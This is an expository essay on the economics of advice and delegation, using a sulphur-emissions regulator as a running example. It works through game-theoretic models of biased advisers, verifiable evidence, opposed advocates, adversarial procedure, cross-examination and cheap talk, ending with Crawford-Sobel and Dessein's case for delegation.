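# Advice from Opposed Advocates and the Choice to Delegate: How the Principal's Competence Matters

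## The decision problem and the kinds of competence

The theory of advice and delegation, a branch of economics and political science, studies decisions in which the person responsible knows less than the people around her, and those people have different goals from hers. Economists call her the principal, and the decision should serve her goals. The problem is an old one. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) quotes Max Weber on rulers who wished to use the knowledge of experts "without having to abdicate in their favor". Its modern example is the Bush administration, which included both Colin Powell, who opposed the Iraq War, and Donald Rumsfeld, who supported it.

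In an invented example, a regulator must set a limit on the sulphur dioxide that power plants may emit. People fall ill if the limit is too loose, and plants that do little harm close if it is too tight. An industry group wants a loose limit and an environmental group wants a tight one, whatever the facts are. The regulator can study the question and decide alone, hear both groups and then decide, or delegate the decision to an agent. The agent might be a technical agency whose engineers know the plants far better than she does but care a little more than she does about keeping them open.

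Which of these serves her best depends on how competent she is, and competence turns out to be several different things.

### State, action and loss

The state, written θ, is the unknown fact on which the best action depends. Here θ is the limit the regulator would choose if she knew everything about the harm and the cost. The action, a, is the limit she sets. Her loss is the squared distance between them, (a − θ)², so a miss of two units produces four times the loss of a miss of one. Theorists like squared loss partly because it keeps the algebra short, since the principal's best action is her expected value of θ. It also treats limits that are too loose or too tight by the same amount as equally bad, which a regulator worried about irreversible damage might well dispute.

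Bias, written b, is the distance between the action an adviser or agent wants and the one the principal wants. If the right limit is θ, an agent with bias b wants θ + b. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, considers a financial adviser who earns commission on whatever the client invests. The adviser cares about giving good advice, but he would always like the client to invest somewhat more than suits her. An advocate, by contrast, wants the same outcome whatever the value of θ. Two advocates are opposed when what one gains the other loses, as with the industry group and the environmental group.

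Expected loss splits into two parts. Call the error a − θ, and write it as its average, m, plus a remainder, r, that averages zero. Then (m + r)² = m² + 2mr + r². The middle term averages out to nothing, which leaves

expected loss = (average error)² + variance of the error.

When loss is the squared error, expected loss equals squared bias plus variance. A regulator whose limits are always exactly one unit too loose has an expected loss of 1, all of it squared bias. A regulator who is right on average but misses by one unit, in either direction at random, also has an expected loss of 1, all of it variance. More information reduces variance and leaves a constant bias unchanged, but anyone who knows the size of that bias can subtract it. The same arithmetic applies when the bias comes from aiming at a measurable proxy for the real goal, such as chimney readings in place of illness.

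Delegation trades variance for bias. An agent who knows θ perfectly and acts on his own wishes produces a loss of b², with no variance. A principal who acts alone on her best estimate has no average error, so her expected loss is all variance. The same two terms appear in the model of Migrow and colleagues, where a leader with squared loss hears advisers and then decides for herself. Her expected loss is the variance that remains after she combines her own information with theirs. Each adviser expects that same loss plus his own b², because she aims for her own ideal point rather than his. Leaving aside the cost of consultation, the leader and her advisers would therefore all prefer, before anyone learns anything, that more information reach her. But once an adviser has seen the facts, he is tempted to shade his report, which limits how much she learns.

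### What a neutral adviser is worth

The value of advice is the principal's expected loss without it minus her expected loss with it. The natural benchmark is an unbiased adviser who always tells the truth.

Suppose that before anyone studies the question the regulator's uncertainty about θ has variance 1. To make this concrete, let one unit be 10 milligrams per cubic metre, so that a guess made in ignorance typically misses by about 10 milligrams. Her own precision, p, is the accuracy of her private information before any advice, expressed as the inverse of its error variance. A regulator with p = 4 holds a private estimate whose error variance is one quarter. The adviser has an estimate of precision q. If the errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, precisions add. The regulator starts with 1, her own study brings p, the adviser brings q, and the variance that remains is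 one over the total. Her best action is an average of her starting guess and the two estimates, weighted by precision. Hence

value of advice = 1/(1 + p) − 1/(1 + p + q).

For an adviser of precision q = 4 the figures are these:

| Own precision p | Expected loss without advice | Expected loss with advice | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

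The adviser cuts an ignorant regulator's typical miss from 10 milligrams to about 4.5. For a regulator as well informed as the adviser, the typical miss falls from 4.5 milligrams to about 3.3. Measured by the reduction in loss, honest advice is worth nine times as much to the ignorant regulator. A better adviser could not help the informed regulator much more, since even a perfect adviser could remove only the loss that regulator faces without advice, which is 0.20 at p = 4.

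Delegation likewise becomes less attractive as the regulator's own precision rises. If an agent with the same precision of 4 and a bias of half a unit (5 milligrams) decides on his own information, the expected loss is 0.20 of variance plus 0.25 of squared bias, or 0.45. An ignorant regulator deciding alone would lose 1.00 and one with p = 1 would lose 0.50, so delegation helps the first a lot and the second slightly. A regulator with p = 4 would lose only 0.20 deciding alone, so delegating would more than double her loss.

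Other information can lower or raise the value of honest advice. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls pieces of information substitutes when each adds less for someone who already has the others, and complements when each adds more. Independent errors tend to make them substitutes. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) proves a result of this kind for games. If one signal is independent of the rest given the state, having it lowers the most a player could gain from a further signal.

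Without independence, the result can reverse. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives a counterexample that amounts to asking whether two coin tosses came out different. Seeing one toss doesn't help answer the question, but seeing both settles it. An emissions regulator could face something similar when working out who breathes the smoke from chimneys. This takes both a wind map and an inventory of the chimneys, so an honest inventory is worth more to a regulator who already has the map.

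The kind of decision matters too. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call signals substitutes only if they make each other less valuable in every decision problem, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the regulator can only close a plant or leave it open, and would close it only after two independent warnings. A warning is then worthless to a regulator who has no other, but it leads a regulator who already has one to close the plant. The benchmark therefore does not hold for all advice. It describes the ordinary case, in which the principal and adviser have separately studied the same question and the action can be adjusted in small steps.

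### Three kinds of competence

Own precision is what people usually mean by expertise. A principal can have a lot of it and still be bad at using advisers, or be fairly good at using them without having any.

Discrimination, written λ, is how reliably the principal picks the better of two proposals that other people put to her. The measure comes from Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, who study courts that must choose between two interpretations of the same evidence. Let L₁ and L₂ be the likelihoods of the two interpretations, meaning how probable each would make the evidence that the court has in front of it. The court picks the first with probability

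L₁^λ / (L₁^λ + L₂^λ).

At λ = 0, the court chooses either account with equal probability. As λ grows without limit, it always picks the likelier account. If one account is twice as likely as the other, a court with λ = 1 chooses it two times in three, and a court with λ = 3 chooses it eight times in nine. Froeb and colleagues give the example of lay tribunals that hear merger cases. Each side brings an economist with a mathematical model that predicts prices after the merger. The tribunal's members could not have built either model, but they must judge which is more credible. A tribunal that does this well has discrimination but almost no precision of its own.

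Strategic sophistication is the ability to infer what an interested adviser has left out or exaggerated. Ottaviani contrasts a sophisticated investor with a naive one, who follows her adviser's recommendation to the letter. The naive investor in effect delegates the decision without choosing to, and she can do worse than if she had delegated it openly. In Ottaviani's model, the adviser cannot tell which kind of investor he is facing. If half the investors are sophisticated and his bias is 0.1, he recommends 0.2 more than the truth. Sophisticated investors subtract 0.2 and lose nothing, while naive ones lose 0.04, four times the 0.01 they would have lost by openly letting him choose. He exaggerates more as the share of sophisticated investors rises, which increases the naive investors' losses.

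An ordinary person can have one of these abilities without the others. An engineer who has measured sulphur for thirty years may still take a lobbyist's folder of studies for the whole literature. A trial lawyer who cannot read an emissions chart may notice at once that the industry submission covers only nine of twelve plants, and ask about the other three. The same lawyer may have no idea which of two rival models of smoke dispersal is better.

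The kinds of competence overlap slightly. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, cites a finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence, which is called the "CSI effect". Rappoport interprets this as jurors expecting more evidence to be available and holding its absence against the prosecutor. Knowing what tests a laboratory can run gives a juror no direct information about whether the defendant is guilty, but it helps the juror notice when evidence is missing.

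### Evidence, talk and equilibrium

What a principal needs from these abilities depends on how her advisers can mislead her. Verifiable evidence is evidence that an adviser can withhold but cannot fake, such as a plant's certified monitoring records. Rappoport cites criminal trials, financial audits and investment pitches as settings where people communicate largely through such evidence. The danger in these settings is omission, so a rational principal is sceptical and attributes an incomplete file partly to the adviser hiding something unfavourable. She cannot attribute it entirely to hiding, because an adviser who has no evidence usually cannot prove that he has none.

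Cheap talk is a claim that the speaker can make without penalty and that nobody can check. "We would have to close if the limit went below forty" is cheap talk until someone checks the company's accounts. Such claims are informative only to the extent that the two sides' interests overlap. Ottaviani shows why an adviser with any bias cannot be both completely honest and completely believed. If the principal believed every report, an adviser who saw that the state was 0 would report b, and she would then take exactly the action he wanted.

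An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Theorists mostly model advice with perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The adviser sends whichever available message leads to the action he likes best. The principal works out what each message implies, given how advisers behave, and takes her best action. If she receives a message she never expected, she must still act on some belief about who could have sent it. If a regulator takes silence from the industry group to mean that it has no study, the group will withhold every unfavourable study. Silence then becomes a bad sign and her reading is wrong, so these two strategies are not an equilibrium. The concept assumes that the principal is strategically sophisticated, meaning that she can follow this reasoning, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when she can't.

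Knowing that a principal is more competent does not settle whether she should listen to advice more or less. In the benchmark with an honest adviser, a more competent principal gains less from advice, but with interested advisers she needs some competence to gain anything. Suppose the two groups propose limits two units either side of the right one, and a regulator with λ = 0 feels obliged to adopt one of them. Her expected loss is 4, compared with 1 if she had ignored both groups and kept her starting guess. Better discrimination would raise the value of hearing the groups, and a sharper sense of how far each side exaggerates might too.

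Even the precision of the decision-maker's own information can help or hurt her when the adviser has a stake in the decision. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey, describes a result by Watson in which an expert tells the truth because his observations are correlated with the decision-maker's and her information is likely to lead her to a decision he likes. By contrast, *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) gives an example of an art buyer who does better by knowing nothing about art.

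Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider advisers with verifiable information. They find that a principal who is both well informed and strategically sophisticated may not need competition between advisers. If she lacks either quality, competition is not generally enough. But if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for prior knowledge and sophistication. In that case, the principal least able to judge the question herself would gain the most from hearing both sides.

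## Opposed advocates whose evidence can be checked

Milgrom and Roberts claim that opposition between advisers can substitute for competence in the person they advise. The claim rests on several premises, some more important than others. Starting with a case in which a single biased adviser is enough helps show which premises matter most.

### Why one interested party can be enough

Suppose the right sulphur limit is 30, 40, 50 or 60 milligrams, and the regulator thinks all four are equally likely. The industry group knows the right limit, has certified records that prove it, and wants the loosest limit it can get. If the regulator learned nothing more, it would set the limit at the average, 45.

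If the right limit is 60, the group will show its records, because silence would get it only 45. A regulator who understands this will take silence to mean that the limit is not 60 and set it at 40, the average of the other three, so a group whose records prove 50 will also show them. That leaves 30 and 40, with an average of 35, so a group that can prove 40 will show its records too, and silence can only mean 30. The regulator learns the right limit every time, although the group would have preferred to keep her ignorant when the limit is 30 or 40.

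Economists call this argument unravelling, and it also covers half-truths. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes the original game, in which a seller can prove that his product meets one standard without mentioning a stricter one that it fails. If the buyer assumes that the product meets no stricter standard than the one proved, the seller gains by proving the strictest standard it meets.

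In Milgrom and Roberts, this requires the principal to be strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and what the interested party wants. If she doesn't know that the group likes loose limits, she can't tell whether it is withholding a 30 or a 60. If she has never heard that power plants also emit mercury, she won't notice that the submission leaves it out. She must also be sure that the group has the records, since otherwise it may be silent because it has none.

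*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), in its account of the same theory, describes an unsophisticated principal as one who becomes informed only if she actually receives information, so she infers nothing from silence. In the example, the group shows her a 50 or a 60 but hides a 30 or a 40, in which case she sets 45. One-sided advice still halves her expected loss, from 125 to 62.5 squared milligrams. But every mistake she now makes is too loose, by 5 milligrams on average over the four cases.

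There is some evidence that most people resemble the second regulator. Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, ran a laboratory experiment in which subjects had to learn from information that was biased because they could not observe part of it. Anyone who understood this selection problem could easily have corrected for it. Essentially no subject did so optimally, though their choices were far from random. The subjects lacked a regulator's staff and years of experience with lobbyists, but the result makes it hard to treat full sophistication as the normal case.

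### What opposition adds

If the environmental group also holds these records, it shows them when they prove that the right limit is 30 or 40, because it wants a strict limit. The industry group shows them when they prove that the right limit is 50 or 60. The regulator again learns the right limit every time, without inferring anything from either group's silence. She doesn't need to know which group wants what, because she only has to read the certified records she is shown.

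The same argument applies to any mistaken limit. The limit is either too loose or too strict, so one of the groups would prefer the correct one. That group has the proof and can get the limit corrected by showing it, so no mistake can survive in equilibrium. A second industry group would add nothing, because it would hide the same records as the first. Milgrom and Roberts therefore require sufficiently opposed interests, not just competition.

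The word "sufficiently" matters because a union and an employer may disagree about nearly everything and still both hope that the inspector never sees the records that would close the plant. On that question the inspector in effect has one adviser. Milgrom and Roberts also describe a second case, in which the decision-maker is trying to advance the welfare of the parties. If the right decision is the one that maximises their combined welfare, a worse decision must hurt at least one of them, who then has a reason to produce the evidence. Outside these two cases, they find that only competition combined with sophisticated scepticism is enough.

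### When one side lacks the evidence

The result depends on the assumption that whoever would lose from a mistake has the evidence to correct it. Opposed interests give the environmental group a motive to show the records, but it may not have them. If it obtains them only half the time, the unsophisticated regulator will set 45 in half the cases where the truth is 30 or 40. Her expected loss is then about 31, which is half of what it was with the industry group alone but still well above zero.

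Sophistication does not fully solve this problem. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court that must find for a plaintiff or a defendant. In their numerical example, each side is equally likely to be in the right. Every case contains one piece of evidence that points to the side in the right seven times in ten, and half the cases also contain a second piece that proves which side that is. A party whose search succeeds finds all the evidence and chooses what to show. If the first piece favours the plaintiff but the second proves him wrong, a plaintiff who has found both shows only the first. The defendant then wins by producing the second piece if his search also succeeded, but if it failed, the plaintiff wins a case he should lose.

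In equilibrium the plaintiff finds the evidence 86% of the time and the defendant 50%. So when a plaintiff shows one favourable piece and nobody contradicts him, there is about a 13% chance that he is hiding a decisive one. The court in the model reasons perfectly and knows this, but it still rules for him because he has about a 61% chance of being in the right. Overall, it rules correctly in 76.8% of cases, compared with 85% if it could see all the evidence.

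The same premise also matters for the choice between an adversarial procedure, in which the parties make their own cases, and an inquisitorial one, in which the decision-maker investigates for herself. An opponent needs some clue to the hidden facts to know what to ask for, however strong the incentive to expose the other side. The case for the adversarial procedure is therefore weaker where only one party knows the facts.

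### Naive juries and evidence that costs money

The models so far assume that evidence is free to those who have it. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) study litigants who must pay to produce evidence and a jury that is prejudiced as well as naive. They find that the jury still reaches the full-information decision, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

Botelho explains their model with a coin. The coin's chance of landing heads is the defendant's true degree of liability, which both litigants know but the jury does not. Each side pays for flips. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads and the defendant shows only tails, and the jury treats what it sees as a fair sample. The jury's prejudice is a set of imaginary flips from before the trial, which it adds to the real ones.

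A short calculation shows why this can work. Let h be the true chance of heads, and let H and T be the total heads and tails in the jury's count, imaginary ones included. Its estimate is H/(H + T). One more head raises the estimate by about T/(H + T)². If a flip costs c, as a share of the amount at stake, the plaintiff pays c/h on average for each head, since he needs 1/h flips to get one. One more tail lowers the estimate by about H/(H + T)² and costs the defendant c/(1 − h). Each side keeps flipping until the gain from another success equals its cost:

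T/(H + T)² = c/h and H/(H + T)² = c/(1 − h).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives H/T = h/(1 − h), so the jury's estimate is exactly h, whatever its prejudice. Suppose h is 0.6, a flip costs a thousandth of the stake, and the jury starts with two imaginary heads and eight imaginary tails. The plaintiff will show 142 heads and the defendant 88 tails, which brings the totals to 144 and 96 and the estimate to 0.6. A jury that started with five of each would have seen 139 heads and 91 tails and reached the same estimate. The side that the jury disfavours shows more flips, and the favoured side shows fewer by the same number.

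The cancellation occurs only if both sides produce evidence. If each flip instead costs a fiftieth of the stake, the defendant does best to show nothing and rely on the jury's prejudice. The plaintiff then stops after five or six heads, with the estimate at about 0.48. The sides must also face similar costs. If flips are cheap for both but the defendant pays half as much per flip as the plaintiff, the same equations give 0.43, and the jury has no way of noticing. An industry group that owns the monitoring equipment is in roughly the defendant's position when it argues against volunteers with hand-held meters.

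Whether competition removes the prejudice also depends on the form the prejudice takes. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), whose result Botelho also recounts, replaced the additive prejudice with a multiplicative one and found that competition no longer removed it and in some circumstances made it worse. In the coin example, a jury that gives each head half the weight of a tail ends at 0.43 even when costs are equal. More heads can outnumber the fixed number of imaginary tails in the additive model, but in the multiplicative model the jury discounts every new head too. The multiplicative model seems closer to the truth for a principal who distrusts one kind of evidence on principle, such as company data or anything from an activist.

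### Extremes and averages

A principal could avoid all this by appointing a neutral investigator. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare adversarial and inquisitorial courts as ways of estimating a quantity. The adversarial court uses the most favourable piece of evidence each party produces, while the idealised inquisitorial court averages a sample. The parties are better informed but the inquisitor is neutral, and neither regime dominates.

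Two cherry-picked extremes can give a better estimate than an honest average. Suppose ten measurements are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the court wants to estimate the centre of the range. One advocate shows the highest measurement, the other shows the lowest, and the court takes their midpoint. The variance of that midpoint is 1/(2 × 11 × 12), or 0.0038, while the variance of the average of all ten is 1/(12 × 10), or 0.0083. Both estimates are right on average, so their variances equal their expected squared errors, and the error of the neutral average is more than twice that of the midpoint.

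This is because the distribution has hard edges. On average, the highest of ten draws is one eleventh of the range below the top, and the lowest is equally close to the bottom, so their average is a good estimate of the centre. The eight draws in between provide little information about where the edges are, and including them in the average only adds noise.

Normal draws, which follow the bell curve, have no upper or lower limit. The most extreme of ten can be moderately or very far from the centre, and most of the information about the centre comes from the draws near the middle. For ten normal draws with variance 1, the average has a variance of 0.10 and the midpoint of the extremes has a variance of about 0.19, so the ranking reverses and the average is the better estimate. Its relative advantage grows with more data, because its variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of draws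 while the midpoint hardly improves.

The advocates' method also depends on both sides making equal effort. If the industry group takes ten measurements from the first distribution and its opponent takes two, their best measurements will average 0.91 and 0.33. The midpoint is then 0.62 instead of 0.50, and the squared bias alone is 0.015, nearly double the whole loss from the neutral average. A principal who knew how many measurements each side had taken could correct for this, but a naive principal does not know, and the parties are unlikely to volunteer the number.

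So the choice between advocates and a neutral study depends partly on the kind of evidence. The extremes are informative when the facts set firm limits, such as the lowest emission rate any plant has achieved. But if there are many noisy studies, any of which could be far too high or too low by chance, the principal should want the average.

### Silence and the burden of proof

Often neither side can prove its case. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) shows that the adversarial procedure's advantage lies in these inconclusive contests and comes from allocating the burden of proof. The adversarial procedure is strictly better than the inquisitorial one even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

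In a simplified case, a plaintiff and a defendant are equally likely to be in the right, and a single document would settle the dispute. The plaintiff finds the document 80% of the time if he looks for it, and the defendant 40%. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds it 60% of the time, the average of the two. When she doesn't find it, she has to guess and is right half the time, so 80% of her rulings are correct.

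Suppose she listens to the parties instead. Each shows the document only if it helps him. Neither shows anything in 20% of the cases where the plaintiff is right and 60% of those where the defendant is right. When neither shows anything, the defendant is therefore three times as likely as the plaintiff to be right, so she should find for him. This puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, who is better informed. She then errs only when the plaintiff is right but cannot prove it, which happens in 10% of all cases, so she is correct in 90%.

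An arbitrator learns quite a lot from a party's silence if that party would probably have found the document and would have shown it had it helped him, whereas an investigator who finds nothing learns nothing. Shin traces the advantage of relying on the parties to increasing marginal returns to a party's information, which the arbitrator's own information lacks. In the simplified case, raising the plaintiff's chance of finding the document adds no accuracy while it stays below the defendant's, because the burden lies on the defendant. Above that point, every further ten percentage points adds five points of accuracy. Raising the arbitrator's own chance by ten points adds five points of accuracy at any level. If the two parties are equally well informed, the advantage disappears in this simplified case, and both procedures are 80% accurate.

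All this requires the principal to know which side was better placed to find the evidence. If she mistakenly puts the burden on the defendant, she is right in only 70% of cases and would have done better to investigate herself. When both sides held all the records, their opposition made up for a principal's lack of sophistication, but here it does not.

It is doubtful that people reason this way. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested the hypothesis in a laboratory by examining how decision-makers divided the amount at stake when the proceedings had not revealed the decisive facts. They did not draw the inference that Shin's theory attributes to them, and those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to split the amount equally. In the example above, an equal split ignores the information that silence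 provides. With squared loss, the best division after silence gives the plaintiff a quarter, for an expected loss of 0.19, and an equal split raises that to 0.25. The increase is modest, but it occurs in the very cases where the adversarial procedure was supposed to be superior.

### Who will go and look

The comparison so far has mostly assumed that people will search for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask in *Advocates* how a principal can get them to do so, and their answer gives a reason to employ advocates even when neutral investigators are available.

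In the model of Beniers and colleagues, the principal can move in either direction or keep the status quo. The regulator, for example, can tighten the limit, loosen it or leave it unchanged. She should tighten it if there is evidence only for tightening, loosen it if there is evidence only for loosening, and leave it unchanged if there is evidence for both or neither. Searching for evidence on each side takes effort that she cannot observe. A contract can refer only to the decision, not to the evidence, because a court could not verify the evidence later.

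Suppose she hires one investigator to search both sides. The limit stays if he finds nothing, and it also stays if he finds strong evidence on both sides, because the two pieces cancel. A contract based on decisions must pay him the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish an investigator who did no work from one who searched both sides thoroughly. If the contract pays him a bonus when the limit changes, then once he has evidence for tightening it, searching the other side can only lose him the bonus.

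Suppose each search costs 1 and succeeds with probability x, and the investigator earns a bonus whenever the limit changes. The limit changes with probability 2x(1 − x) if he searches both sides and x if he searches only one. The bonus must therefore be at least 1/[x(1 − 2x)] to make the second search worth its cost. With x = 0.4, that minimum is 12.5, and his expected pay is 6 for searches that cost him 2. When x reaches one half, no bonus is large enough, because a second search no longer makes a change in the limit more likely.

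Now suppose she hires two people, and promises one a bonus if the limit tightens and the other a bonus if it loosens. Each wins if he finds something and his opponent does not, which has probability x(1 − x). A bonus of 1/[x(1 − x)], about 4.2, therefore gives each an expected payment of 1, which exactly covers his cost. The principal pays 2 in total instead of 6 for the same two searches. She has deliberately made her advisers partisan, so neither gains from neglecting his own side, and she needs no knowledge of the subject to keep them working.

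*Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory from contracts that depend only on the decision to contracts that also depend on the information the adviser provides. It still concludes that the decision-maker prefers partisan advocacy to other arrangements.

Timing is a greater difficulty. Suppose the advocate for tightening finds a damning health study in the spring. The advocate for loosening can now at best keep the present limit, for which his contract pays nothing, so he stops searching. Beniers and colleagues show that to keep him searching, the principal must also reward him when the status quo survives. But then he might be rewarded for doing nothing, and she must pay both advocates more than their effort costs to make them work. They propose that the advocates search in turn, and that the principal set the second one's reward after seeing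 what the first has found. They point to European budgets, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut. Searching in turn removes the overpayment if each advocate searches for one period, but it makes the decision slower or the search less complete.

A regulator cannot write the contracts of the outside lobbies it hears, and a more basic objection applies here. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in Concealable Information by Biased Experts*, study advocates who pay for their own information, may conceal it, and care about what the principal ends up believing. They find that one advocate's search reduces the other's incentive to search, even when the two are opposed.

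The reason is what the principal infers from silence. Suppose the limit is equally likely to need loosening or not, and the industry group can discover the truth half the time. If it is the only adviser and says nothing, a sophisticated regulator lowers her estimate that loosening is right from one half to one third. Proof would raise it to 1, a gain of two thirds for the group. Now add an environmental group that also discovers the truth half the time. If both are silent, the regulator reasons that the environmental group would have spoken up if it had found anything against loosening, so her estimate stays at one half. Proof now gains the industry group only one half. The group has a quarter less reason to look for it, because its opponent's silence already counts in its favour.

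Kartik, Lee and Suen conclude that the principal may do better with a single biased expert even when an opposed one is available. In the example, this effect comes from the regulator's sophistication. If she read nothing into silence, her belief would stay at one half in either case, and having an opponent would not make the industry group search less. Opposed advocates are therefore a safer choice for a naive principal than for a sophisticated one, whose skill at interpreting them reduces their effort.

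### Questioning the other side's witnesses

An advocate who lacks evidence of his own can still attack his opponent's through cross-examination. Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination on its own makes rulings less accurate, although the American jurist Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

In their model, cross-examination tests whether a plaintiff who showed one favourable piece of evidence was hiding another. Some truthful plaintiffs fail the test and some deceitful ones pass. The defendant's lawyer decides how harsh to make it. He wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible, but if nearly everyone failed, the court would stop taking failure seriously. So he chooses the harshest test at which failure still persuades the court to rule for the defendant. When a plaintiff fails this test, the court thinks the two sides equally likely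 to be right. Ruling for the defendant instead of the plaintiff therefore makes the court no more accurate, because it prevents some wrongful wins for plaintiffs but creates as many for defendants.

Both sides also search less for evidence. The defendant can rely on questioning instead, and the plaintiff has less to gain from evidence that questioning may discredit. In redirect examination, the plaintiff's own lawyer questions him again to repair the damage. The defendant's lawyer must then choose a test that will still be convincing after redirect, which makes the test much fairer to truthful plaintiffs. The table gives Fluet and Lanzi's results for two kinds of questioning. Under the second kind, a plaintiff's answers more often suggest that he hid something, whether or not he did.

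| Procedure | Truthful plaintiffs who fail | Deceitful plaintiffs who fail | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| First kind, cross-examination only | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| First kind, with redirect | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Second kind, cross-examination only | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
| Second kind, with redirect | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

In one numerical example, even the best of these procedures makes the court less than one percentage point more accurate than it would be if it allowed no questions, and the losses from cross-examination alone are not large either. But whatever the numbers, cross-examination without redirect always reduces accuracy in the model, while cross-examination with redirect can raise or lower it.

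Cross-examination followed by redirect gives the court the same information as its own neutral questioning, provided the court can ask the same questions as the lawyers. This suggests that the regulator should question both groups herself, if she can, before letting them question each other. A regulator who can't think of the questions needs the groups to ask them, and should then let the group under attack reply.

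### Exaggeration at a price

Certified records are an extreme case, since advocates can exaggerate much of what they offer, at some risk of a lawsuit or damage to their reputation. Emons and Fluet (2009) study parties who can misrepresent evidence at a cost, and find that in equilibrium the two never both testify. One party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter expected. A principal who holds a hearing for both sides may therefore hear from only one, even if the procedure is working properly.

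In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (August 2026), Sanesi and Vaccari ask when a second, opposed source helps a receiver who must choose between two actions, such as approving or rejecting a plant. The first source favours approval. It knows the facts and may misreport them, but larger lies carry larger penalties. When the case is close, it gives the same favourable report for a range of facts, only some of which justify approval. The second source knows the same facts, favours rejection and can also lie, subject to a penalty. It can expose the first source's exaggerations and add its own.

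With a single source, almost any degree of honesty can be an equilibrium, depending on how the receiver interprets a report she did not expect. If she is sceptical enough, she gets nearly full information from one source, and adding an opponent can make her worse off. Sanesi and Vaccari therefore apply the same rule for selecting equilibria to the single source and to the competing pair. Under that rule, competition makes the receiver strictly better off when the two sources are mirror images of each other and, more generally, when the second source faces a high enough cost of lying. As that cost rises, the second source's distortions disappear, but its presence still restrains the first.

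Better information that helps the receiver can still lower total welfare. A misled receiver may approve a plant that is bad for her but so profitable for its owner that the total benefit is higher than if she had rejected it. For a principal who cares only about her own loss, the condition on the second source matters, not this effect on total welfare. If the regulator can choose which environmental group to invite, she should prefer one with a scientific reputation to lose over one that merely opposes the industry more fiercely.

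## Advice that cannot be checked, and delegation as the alternative

Now suppose that lying carries no penalty and nobody can check a claim. The regulator knows only that the right sulphur limit lies between 20 and 120 milligrams, with every value equally likely. On a scale where the strictest of these limits is 0 and the loosest is 1, a distance of 0.1 is 10 milligrams. The chief engineer of the technical agency knows the right limit, θ, exactly, but has no records to show her. He would like her to set θ + b. She hears what he says and then sets the limit herself.

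Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published this model in 1982, and most later work on cheap talk starts from it.

### Why the messages become coarse

Let b be 0.1. For the reason Ottaviani gave, the regulator can't take the engineer's figures at face value, and if she learned to subtract 10 milligrams from each, he would add 20. She therefore can't rely on any exact figure, but she can sometimes rely on a vague statement, because an adviser who may only say "strict" or "loose" cannot exaggerate a little.

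Suppose the regulator takes "strict" to mean that the right limit is between 20 and 50 milligrams, and sets the midpoint, 35. She takes "loose" to mean that it is between 50 and 120, and sets 85. If the right limit is exactly 50, the engineer wants 60, which is 25 milligrams from both 35 and 85. He prefers 35 if the right limit is below 50 and 85 if it is above, so he never gains by using the wrong word.

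The same indifference at each boundary makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. The intervals must fit into a total length of 1, so N different messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two are possible. Once b reaches 0.25, only one message is possible, and the regulator learns nothing from it.

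If she knows only that θ lies in an interval of length l, her expected loss is l²/12. Averaging over the N intervals gives

expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. For b = 0.1, the best case is N = 2, with a loss of 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she hears nobody. There is always another equilibrium in which the engineer talks at random and she ignores him. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) follows the usual practice of focusing on the most informative equilibrium, which both sides prefer before the adviser learns θ.

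### Handing over the decision

If the regulator lets the engineer set the limit, he chooses θ + 0.1 and her loss is b², or 0.01. That is a third of her loss when she listens to his advice and sets the limit herself.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal prefers delegating to a better informed agent over communicating with him, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the uniform case, this follows from the formula above. With two or more messages, the second term is at least b², so her loss from communication is always greater than b², her loss from delegation. When communication conveys no information, she decides alone with a loss of 1/12, so delegation is better as long as b is below √(1/12), about 0.289. When b is between 0.25 and 0.289, the regulator can learn nothing from the engineer but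 still does better by letting him decide.

The relative advantage of delegation is greatest when the two nearly agree. For small b, the loss is roughly b/3 from talk and b² from delegation. With a bias of 0.01, or one milligram, the engineer can send seven different messages, but the loss from listening to them is still 33 times the loss from letting him decide.

Delegation works only if the regulator cannot reverse the engineer's decision. His choice of θ + 0.1 reveals θ, so she would like to subtract the 0.1 afterwards. If he expected her to do that, he would exaggerate, and his choice would become cheap talk. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

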